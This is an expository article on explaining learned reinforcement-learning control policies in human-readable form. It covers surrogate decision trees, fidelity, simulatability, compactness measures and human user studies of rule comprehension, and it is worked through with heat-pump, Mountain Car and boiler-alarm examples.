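# Human-readable explanations of learned control policies, and why they need testing on people

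## What is a learned control policy, and what would it mean to explain one?

A control policy is the rule by which a machine picks its next action from what it currently observes. A household thermostat, for example, turns the heat on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C. An engineer wrote that rule, and anyone can read it. In a *learned* control policy, a training process finds the rule by trial and error and usually stores it as the internal numbers of a neural network. Learned policies play video games, drive simulated racing cars and control the heating in simulated homes, often well, but their developers cannot read the rule directly from those numbers. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning therefore try to restate such policies in a form people can read, such as a short decision tree, a small program, a logical formula or a few sentences.

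A home heat pump shows the parts. Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees*, trained a controller for one in simulation. The *state* is what the controller observes at a given moment, here four numbers: the hour of the day, the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and the lowest indoor temperature the household will accept. The *action* is one of five power levels. The *reward* is a score for each step, which the designers set to the negative of (added discomfort + 100 × electricity cost), so that a cold room and a high bill both pull it down. The *policy* maps each state to an action. Give it 6 a.m., 19.5 °C indoors, −3 °C outdoors and a limit of 20 °C, and it returns a power level. (Some policies return a probability for each action instead.)

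Reinforcement learning is the family of training methods that search for a policy with a high total reward over time. Most of these methods discount future rewards by multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ<sup>t</sup>, where γ is a number a little below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. Including future rewards matters for explanation because a good policy may do something that looks wrong at the time, such as heating a warm room at 4 a.m. to reduce heating later in the morning, when energy is expensive.

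Van Puyvelde and colleagues first trained a neural network that outputs five scores for each state, one per power level. Each score estimates the total discounted reward to come, and the policy takes the level with the highest score. It is hard to explain why that level scored highest. Even a modest network with four inputs, two inner layers of 64 units and five outputs contains 4,805 adjustable numbers, called parameters, and each score depends on almost all of them. An engineer can print the whole list, but none of them has to represent a concept like "cold morning". *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) judges it intractable to explain the parameters one by one and build up to an explanation of the whole network.

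### Two routes to a readable policy

One option is to use a decision tree as the policy instead of a network. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) grows such a tree directly by reinforcement learning. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action, such as "if the room is below 20 °C and it is before 7 a.m., run at level 4." The method adds a test only when it would raise the policy's estimated future reward by enough. Earlier methods tried to make the tree predict reward accurately and ended up with much larger trees. The advantage of this approach is that the tree is the policy itself, not a separate description that could be wrong.

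But trees are hard to train this way. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama reported that an earlier method for learning trees directly failed even on cart-pole, a textbook problem of balancing a pole on a moving cart. They instead trained a neural network, then fitted a tree to imitate it. A simpler policy that imitates a complex one is called a *surrogate policy*, and most of the well-known methods produce one.

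Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, describe the usual procedure. The network runs the system while a program records each state and the action the network took there, and an algorithm fits a tree to those pairs. The tree then runs the system. The program records the states the tree reaches, looks up what the network would have done in each, and adds these pairs to the data. The algorithm fits the tree again, and the process repeats for several rounds. The later rounds are needed because a surrogate such as the tree makes small errors that carry it into states the network never reached. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, search for small programs that imitate a network driving a simulated car. They give the example of a candidate program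 that steers into a wall. The network never does that, so the record of its own driving doesn't show what it would do there.

Kohler and colleagues found that fitting once to the network's record gave worse-performing policies than the repeated procedure. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) nevertheless fits its surrogates only to states that the network itself visits, on the ground that these show how the agent really behaves. Both choices are defensible because the two groups want different things from a surrogate. A surrogate that will take over the machine has to cope with its own mistakes, while one that will only describe the network must match the network's behaviour.

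### Fidelity

*Fidelity* is how often a surrogate agrees with the policy it describes. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) computes it as the share of held-out states (those not used to fit the tree) in which the tree and the network choose the same action. When actions are continuous, such as a force, researchers instead measure the distance between the two actions.

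A surrogate can be clear and still be wrong about the original policy. In an invented example, a network controls a heat pump for 100 hours, and an engineer offers a surrogate with one test: *if the room is below the comfort limit, run high; otherwise run low.*

| Situation | Hours | Network | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room warm enough, mild outside | 90 | low | low |
| Room too cold | 6 | high | high |
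| Room warm enough, hard frost outside | 4 | high | low |

The surrogate agrees with the network in 96 of the 100 hours, so its fidelity is 96%. It is easy to read, but it is wrong in every hour of frost, when the network heats ahead of the cold. A householder who used it to find out why the pump roars on frosty nights would get a false answer. Fidelity also depends on which states are counted. Over 100 hours in January, with 40 of them in the bottom row, the same surrogate would agree with the network only 60% of the time.

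A high average fidelity is weak evidence of how well an explanation matches the policy in the cases a reader cares most about. Farooq and Iqbal report 97.9% fidelity for trees that imitate drone policies, measured on 20,000 held-out examples. That leaves roughly 420 disagreements, and you can't tell from the percentage whether they happen in open air or just before a collision. However, they also simulated the original networks and found that the safety figures they had worked out from the trees held to within 0.6 percentage points.

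A surrogate that agrees with a policy on recorded states can also behave differently once it is in control. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree closely matched a pole-balancing network on a fixed set of states, but when it controlled the cart itself, it rapidly switched the force back and forth, where the network had made smooth, damped corrections. *MoËT* (2019) distinguishes reward, which measures how well the surrogate does the job, from fidelity, which measures how closely it matches the original policy. A surrogate might earn high reward by doing the job differently from the original policy, and it would then be a poor explanation of that policy.

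### Simulatability

An explanation must be understandable to a person as well as true to the policy. The most influential account of what this requires is Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), which objected that papers repeatedly called their models interpretable without defining the word. Lipton distinguished several meanings. The one that matters most for policies is *simulatability*, which means that a person can take the input and the model and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton was writing about models that make predictions and set reinforcement learning aside, but Kohler and colleagues apply the idea to policies with little difficulty.

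Lipton noticed that simulatability can mean either that a reader can follow one decision from start to finish or that a reader can take in the whole model. As a decision tree grows, the whole tree becomes hard to take in well before a single decision becomes hard to follow, because each decision uses only one path. Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees, at a depth of 15, have about 1,800 decision nodes each. A patient reader can follow one decision, which takes at most 15 tests, but I doubt that anyone can hold all 1,800 nodes in mind. Lipton concluded that no type of model is interpretable by nature, and that a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

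A reader can also follow how a policy reaches a decision without understanding its strategy. Kohler and colleagues print a complete policy for Mountain Car, an exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The policy uses the car's position and velocity to compute scores for pushing left, coasting and pushing right, then takes the action with the highest score. The score for pushing left is 0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575, and the other two formulas have a similar form. At position −0.5, near the valley floor, and velocity −0.01 (rolling left), the scores are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so the car pushes left. At the same position and velocity +0.01, they are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so it pushes right. A reader with a calculator can reproduce any action without noticing that the car pushes in the direction it is already rolling.

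Sometimes a reader can follow every step of a decision tree without knowing what the steps mean. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, walk through a tree for the video game Ms. Pac-Man. Feature 12 is below 14173.283, so the path goes left; feature 4 is below 2304.729, so it goes left again; feature 2 is below 6694.608, so the policy takes action 7. The comparisons are simple, but a neural network derived the features from the screen image, and a reader can't tell from the tests whether feature 12 has to do with a ghost, a wall or a piece of fruit.

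### Three levels of evaluation

Lipton does not say how to check his "reasonable time" criterion. Doshi-Velez and Kim address this question in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms, and observe that much of the field relied on people knowing interpretability when they see it. They sort evaluations into three levels.

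*Application-grounded* evaluation tests an explanation with real users on the real task. For the heat pump, the experimenter would give service engineers a malfunctioning unit and see whether having the tree helps them find the fault sooner. Doshi-Velez and Kim also propose comparing the result with how much an explanation written by a human expert would have helped, which is a demanding standard.

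*Human-grounded* evaluation still tests explanations on people, but with a simpler task. Volunteers might see the tree and one hour's readings, then name the pump's power level, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation. They could also say what would have to change for the pump to switch to low (counterfactual simulation), or pick the better of two explanations.

*Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses no people. The researcher computes a stand-in for understanding, such as the number of nodes in the tree. This takes little time or money and is sometimes sensible, for instance when a method is still immature or an experiment on people would be unethical. But Doshi-Velez and Kim note that claiming one model is better because it is sparser "assumes someone has run human experiments" to show that sparseness is the right thing to measure. Van Puyvelde and colleagues compare trees of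 3 to 31 decision nodes and explicitly assume that a tree with fewer nodes is easier to interpret.

Doshi-Velez and Kim allow less expensive studies, provided the claim matches the evaluation. A paper that shows its decision trees are smaller, for example, may claim only that. They also accept that some systems need no explanation, either because errors have minor consequences or because long use has shown that the system works.

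### Readers, tasks and a working definition

The readers of a restated policy need different things from it. A developer reads it to find out why the controller fails and which part to change, and may have an afternoon to do so. An operator, in a plant or beside a robot, has to foresee the next action and step in before a mistake, perhaps within seconds. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, point out that to spot a coming mistake the operator also has to know what is going on in the world around the machine. A safety auditor has to establish that something never happens in any state, which following single decisions cannot show. In Farooq and Iqbal's case, a program reads the tree first and checks it against 18 stated properties, and the tree's 1,800 nodes are no great obstacle to it. Another reader is the person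 whom the decision affects, such as the householder with the bill. Lipton argues that for this reader an explanation should contain claims that could turn out false, and offer a way to contest them.

These readers need different statements. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms what they know to a smaller, more opaque one. The program that Verma and colleagues found for a car's accelerator reads only two of 29 sensors. It aims for an engine speed of 0.44 on the sensor's scale if the car is within 0.001 of the middle of the track, and 0.40 otherwise, and corrects deviations from that target with three fixed multipliers. A control engineer, for example, would quickly recognise this as a standard design, but most drivers would not understand even the first line. Verma and colleagues call such policies "human-readable" because of the language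 they are written in, which leaves open which humans they mean.

"Human-readable" is better treated as a claim about which readers can do which task with the statement, how accurately, and in what time. For the heat pump, the claim might be that householders with no technical training, given the tree and the current readings, can name the power level correctly nine times out of ten, within 30 seconds each. This version is useful because an experiment could show it to be false. *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (2024) describes a tree for heating and cooling a building as "fully interpretable" to human experts because each node tests a single input. That description identifies the readers loosely and doesn't specify a task, accuracy or time. Even the literature on simulatability, which requires a reasonable error margin and a reasonable time, has no agreed way to measure either, according to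 *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020).

This definition provides no single score for ranking all methods, and a result for householders may not apply to auditors. It also doesn't address fidelity, so an experimenter has to specify whether a correct answer is what the surrogate would do or what the machine does. For example, if readers correctly predict the output of the one-test surrogate, which has 96% fidelity, in 90 of those 100 hours, their agreement with the heat pump itself could be as low as 86%, if their mistakes and the surrogate's errors fall in different hours, and no higher than 94%.

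## What makes a statement of a policy compact, and what does compactness leave out?

Compactness is how small a statement is by a formal count. Researchers use several counts, and these can disagree about the same policy. Suppose a boiler controller shuts down when at least two of three alarms, A, B and C, are on. As a decision tree, the policy tests A, then B, and tests C only if the first two differ. As a decision set, it has three rules: shut down if A and B are on, shut down if A and C are on, and shut down if B and C are on. (Otherwise the boiler keeps running.)

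### The usual counts

The *depth* of a tree is the number of tests on its longest path, which is three here. Its *leaves* are the points where it specifies an action, and there are six here. In a yes-or-no tree, each test adds exactly one leaf, so a tree with L leaves has L − 1 tests and 2L − 1 nodes in total. The numbers of leaves, tests and nodes therefore give the same information. Depth limits size only loosely, since a tree of depth 18 can have anywhere from 19 to 262,144 leaves. The leaf count doesn't determine depth either. A tree with eight leaves may reach every decision in three tests, or it may need seven for some.

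People usually measure how compact a rule-based policy is by counting its rules and *literals*. A literal is a predicate (a yes-or-no statement about the state) or its negation, such as "A is on" or "A is not on". The alarm policy has three rules and six literals. Neither count depends on whether the order of the rules matters. In a decision set, a reader can take each rule on its own. But if the machine uses the first rule in a list that fits, the tenth rule applies only where the first nine don't fit, so a reader has to know all ten to say when it applies.

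Kohler and colleagues object to node counts because a person working out one action reads only part of the tree. (They time the policy on a computer and measure its size in bytes instead.) The *average decision path length* is an attempt to count just the part that a reader uses. If a statement offers K paths to an action, and path k takes C<sub>k</sub> checks, then

average decision path length = (C<sub>1</sub> + C<sub>2</sub> + … + C<sub>K</sub>) / K

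The alarm tree has two paths of two checks and four paths of three, so its average is 16/6, or about 2.7. This formula treats all paths as equally common. We could instead weight each path by how often the machine takes it. If each alarm is on 1% of the time, independently of the others, the average drops to 2.02, because A and B are almost always both off. The weighted average describes a routine day fairly well, but an engineer who reads the tree after a shutdown will need all three checks about two times in three.

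For a formula, the *symbol count* is the total number of variables, constants and operators, and the *nesting depth* is the number of operators that sit inside one another. Written as "(A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C)", the alarm policy has 11 symbols, not counting brackets, and a nesting depth of two. The equivalent formula "(A and (B or C)) or (B and C)" has only nine symbols but a nesting depth of three. We can't tell from these counts which version is easier to read. A symbol count also gives familiar and unfamiliar symbols the same weight, and a formula that joins fifty predicates with "or" has a nesting depth of just one.

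### The effect of vocabulary

The size of a statement depends heavily on the words or predicates it can use. The table compares three versions of the alarm policy, written as an or-of-ands (groups of literals joined by "and", with "or" between the groups), as the smallest possible decision tree, and in English.

| The boiler shuts down when | Literals in the shortest or-of-ands | Leaves in the smallest tree | Words in English |
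|---|---|---|---|
| at least two of three alarms are on | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| at least three of five alarms are on | 30 | 20 | 8 |
| at least five of nine alarms are on | 630 | 252 | 8 |

The middle row needs at least 30 literals in this format. Suppose only alarms A, B and C of the five are on. Some group in the formula must be true, or the boiler would keep running. If that group left out A, it would stay true if A turned off, and the boiler would shut down with only two alarms on. So the group must include A, B and C. The same argument applies to each of the ten possible trios, so the formula needs ten groups of three, which makes 30 literals.

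English avoids this growth with the counting phrase "at least three of". A formal language needs only one literal if it has a similar predicate, such as "the number of alarms on is 3 or more". The change in vocabulary shortens the statement without changing how the boiler behaves. Comparing the sizes of two statements therefore means little unless both use the same predicates.

Authors can also shorten any statement by moving the complexity into a definition. If "dangerous" stands for the 630-literal formula, then "shut down when dangerous" has one literal. The shorter rule is an improvement for a plant operator who already knows which situations count as dangerous, but nobody else can apply it.

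### From recorded states to a sentence

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, developed a system that lets robots answer people's questions about their policies. The answers are in English, but they too depend on a list of predicates that someone has supplied.

Suppose a designer gives a heat pump three predicates: the room is cold, there is frost outside, and it is night. A householder asks when the pump runs at high power. The program first goes through a record of the pump's behaviour and collects every state in which it chose high power. It then replaces the numbers in each state with the truth values of the three predicates. Thousands of recorded states shrink to at most eight combinations, and in this example five of them turn up:

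- cold, frost, night
- cold, frost, day
- cold, no frost, night
- cold, no frost, day
- not cold, frost, night

A sentence that listed all five would need 15 literals. To shorten it, the program applies the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard way to simplify logical expressions. The algorithm merges combinations that differ in a single predicate, because that predicate makes no difference to the action. The first two combinations merge into "cold and frost" and the next two into "cold and no frost", and these merge again into "cold". The last combination merges with the first (which the algorithm may use twice) to give "frost and night". The algorithm then keeps the smallest set of merged terms that covers all five combinations. The result is "cold, or frost and night", which has three literals. The program then puts the designer's phrases into a fixed template: "I run at high power when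 the room is cold, or when there is frost and it is night."

The minimisation is exact only for the combinations of predicates. If the pump sometimes ran high and sometimes ran low on cold, frosty nights, that combination would appear in the answers for both power levels, and the householder couldn't tell which to expect. The method also takes a lot of computation, because each new predicate doubles the number of possible combinations, and 20 predicates allow more than a million.

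Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, ran the method on several trained networks. For one that lands a simulated spacecraft, the text was long, with an average of 56.9 conditions across their settings. When they turned the explanations back into rules, the rules chose the same action as the network in only 42.8% of the recorded states.

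Terra and colleagues propose a different method that groups similar states and describes only the frequent ones. Their results suggest that shortening an explanation can reduce its fidelity. When they allowed each predicate only two levels, such as low and high, the explanations averaged 14.8 conditions and agreed with the networks in 74.7% of states. With six levels, the explanations averaged 21.3 conditions and agreement rose to 79.8%. They acknowledge that a longer explanation may tire the reader but captures more detail.

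Hayes and Shah claim in their abstract that their system helps non-experts diagnose faults. As support, they cite demonstrations on different types of robot controller, including hand-written logic and deep reinforcement learning. They mention no experiment there in which non-experts read the system's descriptions and looked for a fault. The demonstrations show that the system can produce such descriptions, but the claim about non-experts needs separate evidence.

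### A short summary and its exceptions

People often explain a policy with a summary that isn't quite true. The Mountain Car policy that Kohler and colleagues print is a good test case, because anyone can recompute it. With *x* for the car's position and *v* for its velocity, the three scores it compares are:

- push left: 0.969*x* − 30.830*v* + 0.575
- coast: −0.205*x* + 22.592*v* − 0.630
- push right: −0.763*x* + 8.237*v* + 0.054

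The three formulas have nine symbols each, or 27 in all. A natural summary is "push the way you are moving". It is much easier to remember than the formulas and conveys why the policy works, since pushing with the motion makes the car swing higher each time. The table shows a check of this summary at position −0.5, near the valley floor.

| Velocity | Left score | Coast score | Right score | Policy | Summary |
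|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.020 | 0.71 | −0.98 | 0.27 | left | left |
| −0.005 | 0.24 | −0.64 | 0.39 | right | left (wrong) |
| 0 | 0.09 | −0.53 | 0.44 | right | no answer |
| +0.020 | −0.53 | −0.08 | 0.60 | right | right |
| +0.068 | −2.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | coast | right (wrong) |

The policy switches between left and right where those two scores are equal. At this position, 0.0905 − 30.830*v* = 0.4355 + 8.237*v*, so *v* is about −0.0088. Between that velocity and zero, the car is rolling left and the policy pushes right. The same calculation puts the switch between pushing right and coasting at about +0.067. The standard version of the exercise caps the car's speed at 0.07, so the policy hardly ever coasts at this position. Farther up the right-hand slope, at position 0, it coasts above a velocity of about 0.048.

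A little algebra also gives a shorter version that is accurate apart from rounding, for all positions below about 0.41:

- push left if *v* < 0.0443*x* + 0.0133
- coast if *v* > 0.0476 − 0.0389*x*
- otherwise push right

The two comparisons have 14 symbols in total, about half as many as the original formulas, and choose the same actions. But they probably wouldn't give a newcomer a much better idea of the strategy than the formulas do. The summary "Push the way you are moving" does, though it is sometimes wrong, mostly when the car is slow and is about to change direction or has just done so. The summary is more useful to a student who wants to know how the car gets out of the valley, while someone who has to predict the next push needs the comparisons.

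If the designer gave Hayes and Shah's method only two predicates, "the car is right of −0.5" and "the car is rolling right", the method would describe this policy falsely. The policy pushes right in at least some states under all four combinations, so the minimised answer to "When do you push right?" would be "always", which is very compact but untrue. Terra and colleagues had a similar problem with trained networks for Mountain Car and cart-pole. With two-level predicates, the recorded actions covered every possible combination, and the method produced no explanation.

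### Claims based on size

Recent papers still treat size as a measure of interpretability. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, fit trees of up to 1,024 leaves to trained networks and then cut them back. One of their procedures counts how often the running policy visits each node, removes the least-visited nodes in batches, and measures the smaller tree's reward after each batch. If the reward has dropped too far, it rejects the batch, splits it in half and tries each half separately. For a simulated lunar lander, this reduced the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, while the average reward fell from 236.5 to 206.4.

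Ringer and Tokic report "consistent interpretability improvements", by which they mean fewer leaves. After each round of pruning, they merge neighbouring leaves that name the same action, which makes the tree smaller without changing any decision. The smaller tree is surely no harder to read, but a leaf count measures only one way of writing the policy down. A bigger concern is that pruning by visits starts with the branches for rare situations. The reward check saves a rarely used branch only if losing it lowers the reward enough in the test runs, so it can't save a branch needed only in an emergency that never comes up in those runs.

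Ringer and Tokic themselves doubt that counting leaves is enough. They note that a larger tree with clear attributes might be more readable than a smaller one, and that user studies are still needed to find out how pruning affects human understanding.

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, are more confident. They trained a network to relieve overloaded lines in a simulated power grid by changing how equipment connects at its substations, then fitted a tree to imitate it. The tree has 199 nodes, including 100 leaves, and a depth of 18. They describe it as "small enough to be inspected directly" but don't report asking any grid operators to inspect it.

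This tree is usually easier to use than its depth suggests. One leaf near the top covers 89.6% of the samples, so most decisions take no more than three tests. That leaf always prescribes action 147, which reconfigures one particular substation. The tree chooses the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. If the leaf covers a similar share of those states, the other 99 leaves contribute at most 10.4 percentage points of that agreement, and always taking action 147 would match the network at least 67.9% of the time. That policy would be nearly as faithful as the tree and far smaller, but an operator couldn't learn from it when to take any other action.

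The tree works well as a controller, keeping the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, compared with 37 for the network. It is weaker as an explanation of the network, partly because it picks a different action in about a fifth of the test states. Dmitruka and Freivalds also found that the network relies mainly on how heavily the lines are loaded, while the tree relies mainly on which equipment connects to which part of a substation. An engineer could therefore read all 199 nodes of the tree correctly and still be wrong about what the network responds to.

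Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, make a more detailed argument from size. Their system, NEXUS, plays video games such as Seaquest, in which a submarine shoots enemies, rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. A short program decides which of three skills to use:

- surface if oxygen is low or the submarine has collected all the divers
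- otherwise, fight if an enemy is close
- otherwise, rescue a diver if one is available
- otherwise, fight

A separate neural network carries out each skill. Emunds and colleagues compare this program with NUDGE, an earlier system whose rules choose individual moves such as up, left and fire.

| Policy for Seaquest | Rules | Predicates | Average decision path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
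| NEXUS, fixed program | 4 | 4 | 3.00 |
| NEXUS, rules plus a learned choice | 2 | 3 | 2.50 |

NEXUS looks far simpler than NUDGE because the counts cover only its top layer. NUDGE's rules specify the submarine's next move. The NEXUS program specifies only that the submarine should, for instance, fight, and a neural network determines whether that means turning, diving or firing. If a count can leave out the neural part, then "do whatever the network does" is one rule with no predicates. Emunds and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They claim to explain why the system selects a skill and what it trained that skill to achieve, but not how it carries the skill out, and they leave a user study to future work. The explanation can still be useful to someone who mainly wants to know the submarine's current goal. NEXUS also plays much better, averaging 2,229 points in the version with the fixed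 program, against 47 for NUDGE.

The path lengths aren't quite comparable either. For NUDGE, Emunds and colleagues count every condition in each failed rule, although a rule fails as soon as one condition is false. For the NEXUS program, they stop counting once a test's outcome is certain. If each failed NUDGE rule took only one check, NUDGE's average would be about 10.4. A comparable figure would be between 10.4 and 23.6, so NEXUS would still have shorter paths, but possibly by a much smaller margin.

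The last row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with an argument from size, because this version of NEXUS is less interpretable than the fixed program but scores better on all three counts. Its rules only narrow down the permitted skills, and a learned scoring function picks one of them. Emunds and colleagues say this makes the choice only partly interpretable, and they recommend the fixed program to people who care most about interpretability.

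### Seven, plus or minus two

Emunds and colleagues also argue that the NEXUS rules are well within the limits of human working memory, which they put at 7 ± 2 concepts. The number comes from a 1956 article by the psychologist George Miller, *The magical number seven, plus or minus two*, though they also cite a more recent experiment on explanations.

Miller reviewed experiments in which people heard a tone and identified it from a set they had learned. They rarely made mistakes with four tones but often did with five or more, and however large the set, they did no better than if they could tell about six tones apart without error. In other experiments he reviewed, people heard a list of digits or words and could repeat about seven items back in order. Miller suspected that the recurrence of seven was a coincidence. He also emphasised that the limit on memory applies to *chunks*, which are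 units the person already knows. The letters F, B, I, C, I, A are two chunks to someone who knows of the FBI and the CIA, but six to someone who knows of neither.

These experiments don't provide a threshold for the size of a policy. Someone reading a set of rules has to check each condition against the current state and keep track of which rules have failed, and neither of Miller's tasks resembles this. The reader doesn't normally have to recite the rules, because they stay on the page. A limit of about seven chunks might matter more to an operator who has to memorize the rules, but the number of chunks depends on what that operator already knows.

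It is also unclear what to count against Miller's limit of about seven items. The NUDGE policy has 46 predicates and 16 rules, both well over the limit. But no rule has more than four conditions, and the rules fall into five natural groups: surfacing, firing, aiming, evading and reaching divers. A reader who takes one rule at a time, or remembers the policy as those five groups, would stay within the limit with NUDGE too.

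## Are shorter and simpler statements easier to understand?

An experimenter can test how the size of a set of rules affects how hard it is to use by changing one size count at a time and seeing how people cope. The counts alone don't show this. Researchers at Harvard and Google ran such experiments in 2018 and 2019, using classification rules that recommend food or medicine rather than control policies. Using these rules is much like working out a single decision of a policy. The reader gets a description of a situation, finds the rule that fits and reads off the output.

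### Rules about aliens

Narayanan and colleagues ran the first study. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) extended the design, with largely the same team, in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*. In both studies, people read decision sets about imaginary aliens. Recipe rules linked settings, such as the weekend, to the foods an alien liked. Clinical rules linked symptoms, such as a sore throat, to classes of drugs. In one recipe rule, an alien that is calm, or that is nodding on a sunny day, wants either spices or both vegetables and grains.

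The researchers chose aliens so that nobody could answer from what they already knew about cooking or medicine. They wrote the rules by hand and gave both domains the same logical structure, so that only the words and the apparent stakes differed. An on-screen dictionary for participants listed which foods counted as grains and which drugs as antibiotics.

The 2019 study used three tasks:

- *Simulation:* given the alien's situation, choose something that would satisfy it.
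- *Verification:* given the situation and a recommendation, say whether the recommendation would satisfy the alien.
- *Counterfactual:* say whether that answer would change if one fact were different, for example if the alien were anxious instead of hoarse.

The 2018 study used only verification. In both years, separate experiments varied the size of the rule set (from 2 to 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each line's output), the number of intermediate concepts (from 1 to 5), and how often the facts in the question appeared in the rules (up to 5 times). The researchers told participants to put accuracy first and speed second. They recorded how long each answer took, whether it was correct, and how easy participants found the rules to use.

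All the participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The researchers recruited 600 people in 2018 and kept 452, then recruited 900 in 2019 and kept 367. Nearly everyone they excluded had failed the practice questions. Some were probably rushing to get paid, but Lage and colleagues also think the rules were hard for laypeople. The results therefore come from people who could handle this kind of logic after a short tutorial, and may understate the difficulty for everyone else.

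### What slowed readers down

The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly. Figures in bold are statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

| Change to the rules | 2018, recipe | 2018, clinical | 2019, recipe | 2019, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | **3.8** | **3.3** | 1.0 | **1.2** |
| One more term in each output | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | **2.4** |
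| One more intermediate concept | **8.4** | **4.6** | **5.9** | **6.0** |
| Naming the concepts instead of spelling them out | **15.3** | **11.8** | **7.9** | **13.0** |
| One more repetition of the relevant facts | **2.4** | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

In the 2019 study, going from two lines to ten slowed readers by 8 or 9 seconds, a significant effect in only one of the two domains. (The paper's text names the recipe domain, but its p-values suggest it was the clinical one.) Going from one intermediate concept to five slowed readers by about 24 seconds, a significant effect in both domains. Repetition had no significant effect in either. Lage and colleagues conclude that designers should pay most attention to new concepts, then to size, and least to repetition.

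The 2018 results don't fully support that order. In the clinical domain, eight extra lines slowed readers by about 26 seconds and four extra concepts by about 18. Repetition also slowed readers significantly in the recipe domain. The delay per line was about two-thirds smaller in the later study, possibly because that experiment fixed the number of times each fact appeared, so a longer rule set may have mostly added lines that a reader could skip.

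The comparison between lines and concepts is also slightly biased against concepts. The researchers designed the questions so that readers had to work through every concept to reach the answer. A fifth concept therefore added a step of reasoning, while a tenth line might only have added more text to scan.

Complexity had much less effect on accuracy. In the 2019 study, none of the changes made a significant difference. In the clinical domain of the 2018 study, accuracy fell as the number of lines grew but rose with the number of concepts, perhaps because the harder rules made people concentrate. Lage and colleagues think their instructions led people to take longer when the task was harder instead of making more errors. In their pilot studies, time limits made people much less accurate, because they preferred guessing to running out of time. An operator with only a few seconds to act might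 therefore make mistakes with rules that only slowed these participants down.

Participants' difficulty ratings mostly followed their response times. In 2019, people in both domains rated rules as harder to use when they had more lines, terms or concepts. However, people on Mechanical Turk earn more per hour when they finish sooner, and Lage and colleagues warn that this could explain why the ratings matched the times. Time is also an unreliable sign of understanding. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) reports only a weak correlation (0.325) between people's accuracy and the time they spent on explanations of game-playing agents.

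The type of question mattered at least as much as the number of lines. In the 2019 size experiment, counterfactual questions took 14 seconds longer than simulation questions in the recipe domain and 21 seconds longer in the clinical domain. Both differences are larger than the time added by eight extra lines, and people also got more of the counterfactual questions wrong. With the same rules in front of them, a householder might find it easy to say what a heat pump will do now but quite hard to say whether it would do the same without the frost.

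### The cost of a new concept

The researchers call an intermediate concept a *cognitive chunk*, which in these experiments means a combination of conditions that may recur in several rules. A rule set can give the chunk a name or spell it out each time. Here is an example adapted from Narayanan and colleagues. With a name, it takes two lines:

- If the alien is coughing or checking the news, it is *windy*.
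- If it is the weekend and *windy*, the alien wants fruit and grains.

Without a name, it takes one:

- If it is the weekend, and the alien is coughing or checking the news, the alien wants fruit and grains.

The researchers expected names to help, because programmers and mathematicians simplify their work by naming things. But names slowed readers by 8 to 15 seconds, and the effect was significant in both domains and both years. A reader who meets *windy* has to find its definition, check it against the facts and go back to the rule, while the unnamed version has everything in one place.

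This result weakens the case for shortening a policy by moving its complexity into definitions. But it may not apply to more meaningful names, since the English meaning of *windy* doesn't help anyone remember that it stands for coughing or checking the news. Lage and colleagues cite *How Does Predicate Invention Affect Human Comprehensibility?* (Schmid and colleagues, 2016), in which intermediate concepts that people could recognise sometimes made simulation faster.

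The names also had little chance to make the explanations easier to understand. In the alien example, the named version uses two literals for the definition and two for each rule, while the unnamed version uses three for each rule. Naming therefore shortens the explanation only if the concept appears in at least three rules. According to the longer report of the 2019 study, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), each named concept appeared only twice. Participants also had no time to get used to a name, because every question was about a new alien and the researchers shuffled the terms to prevent memorisation. Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether the result changes when a concept is familiar or appears more often.

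### When people favour the longer rule

So far, shorter rules have been at least somewhat quicker to use. Other experiments have found that people sometimes favour longer rules, but most of these experiments didn't measure how well people could use them. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) calls one model more *comprehensible* than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more *plausible* if people are more likely to accept it as satisfactory or right. For example, a rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones is comprehensible, but hardly anyone would accept it.

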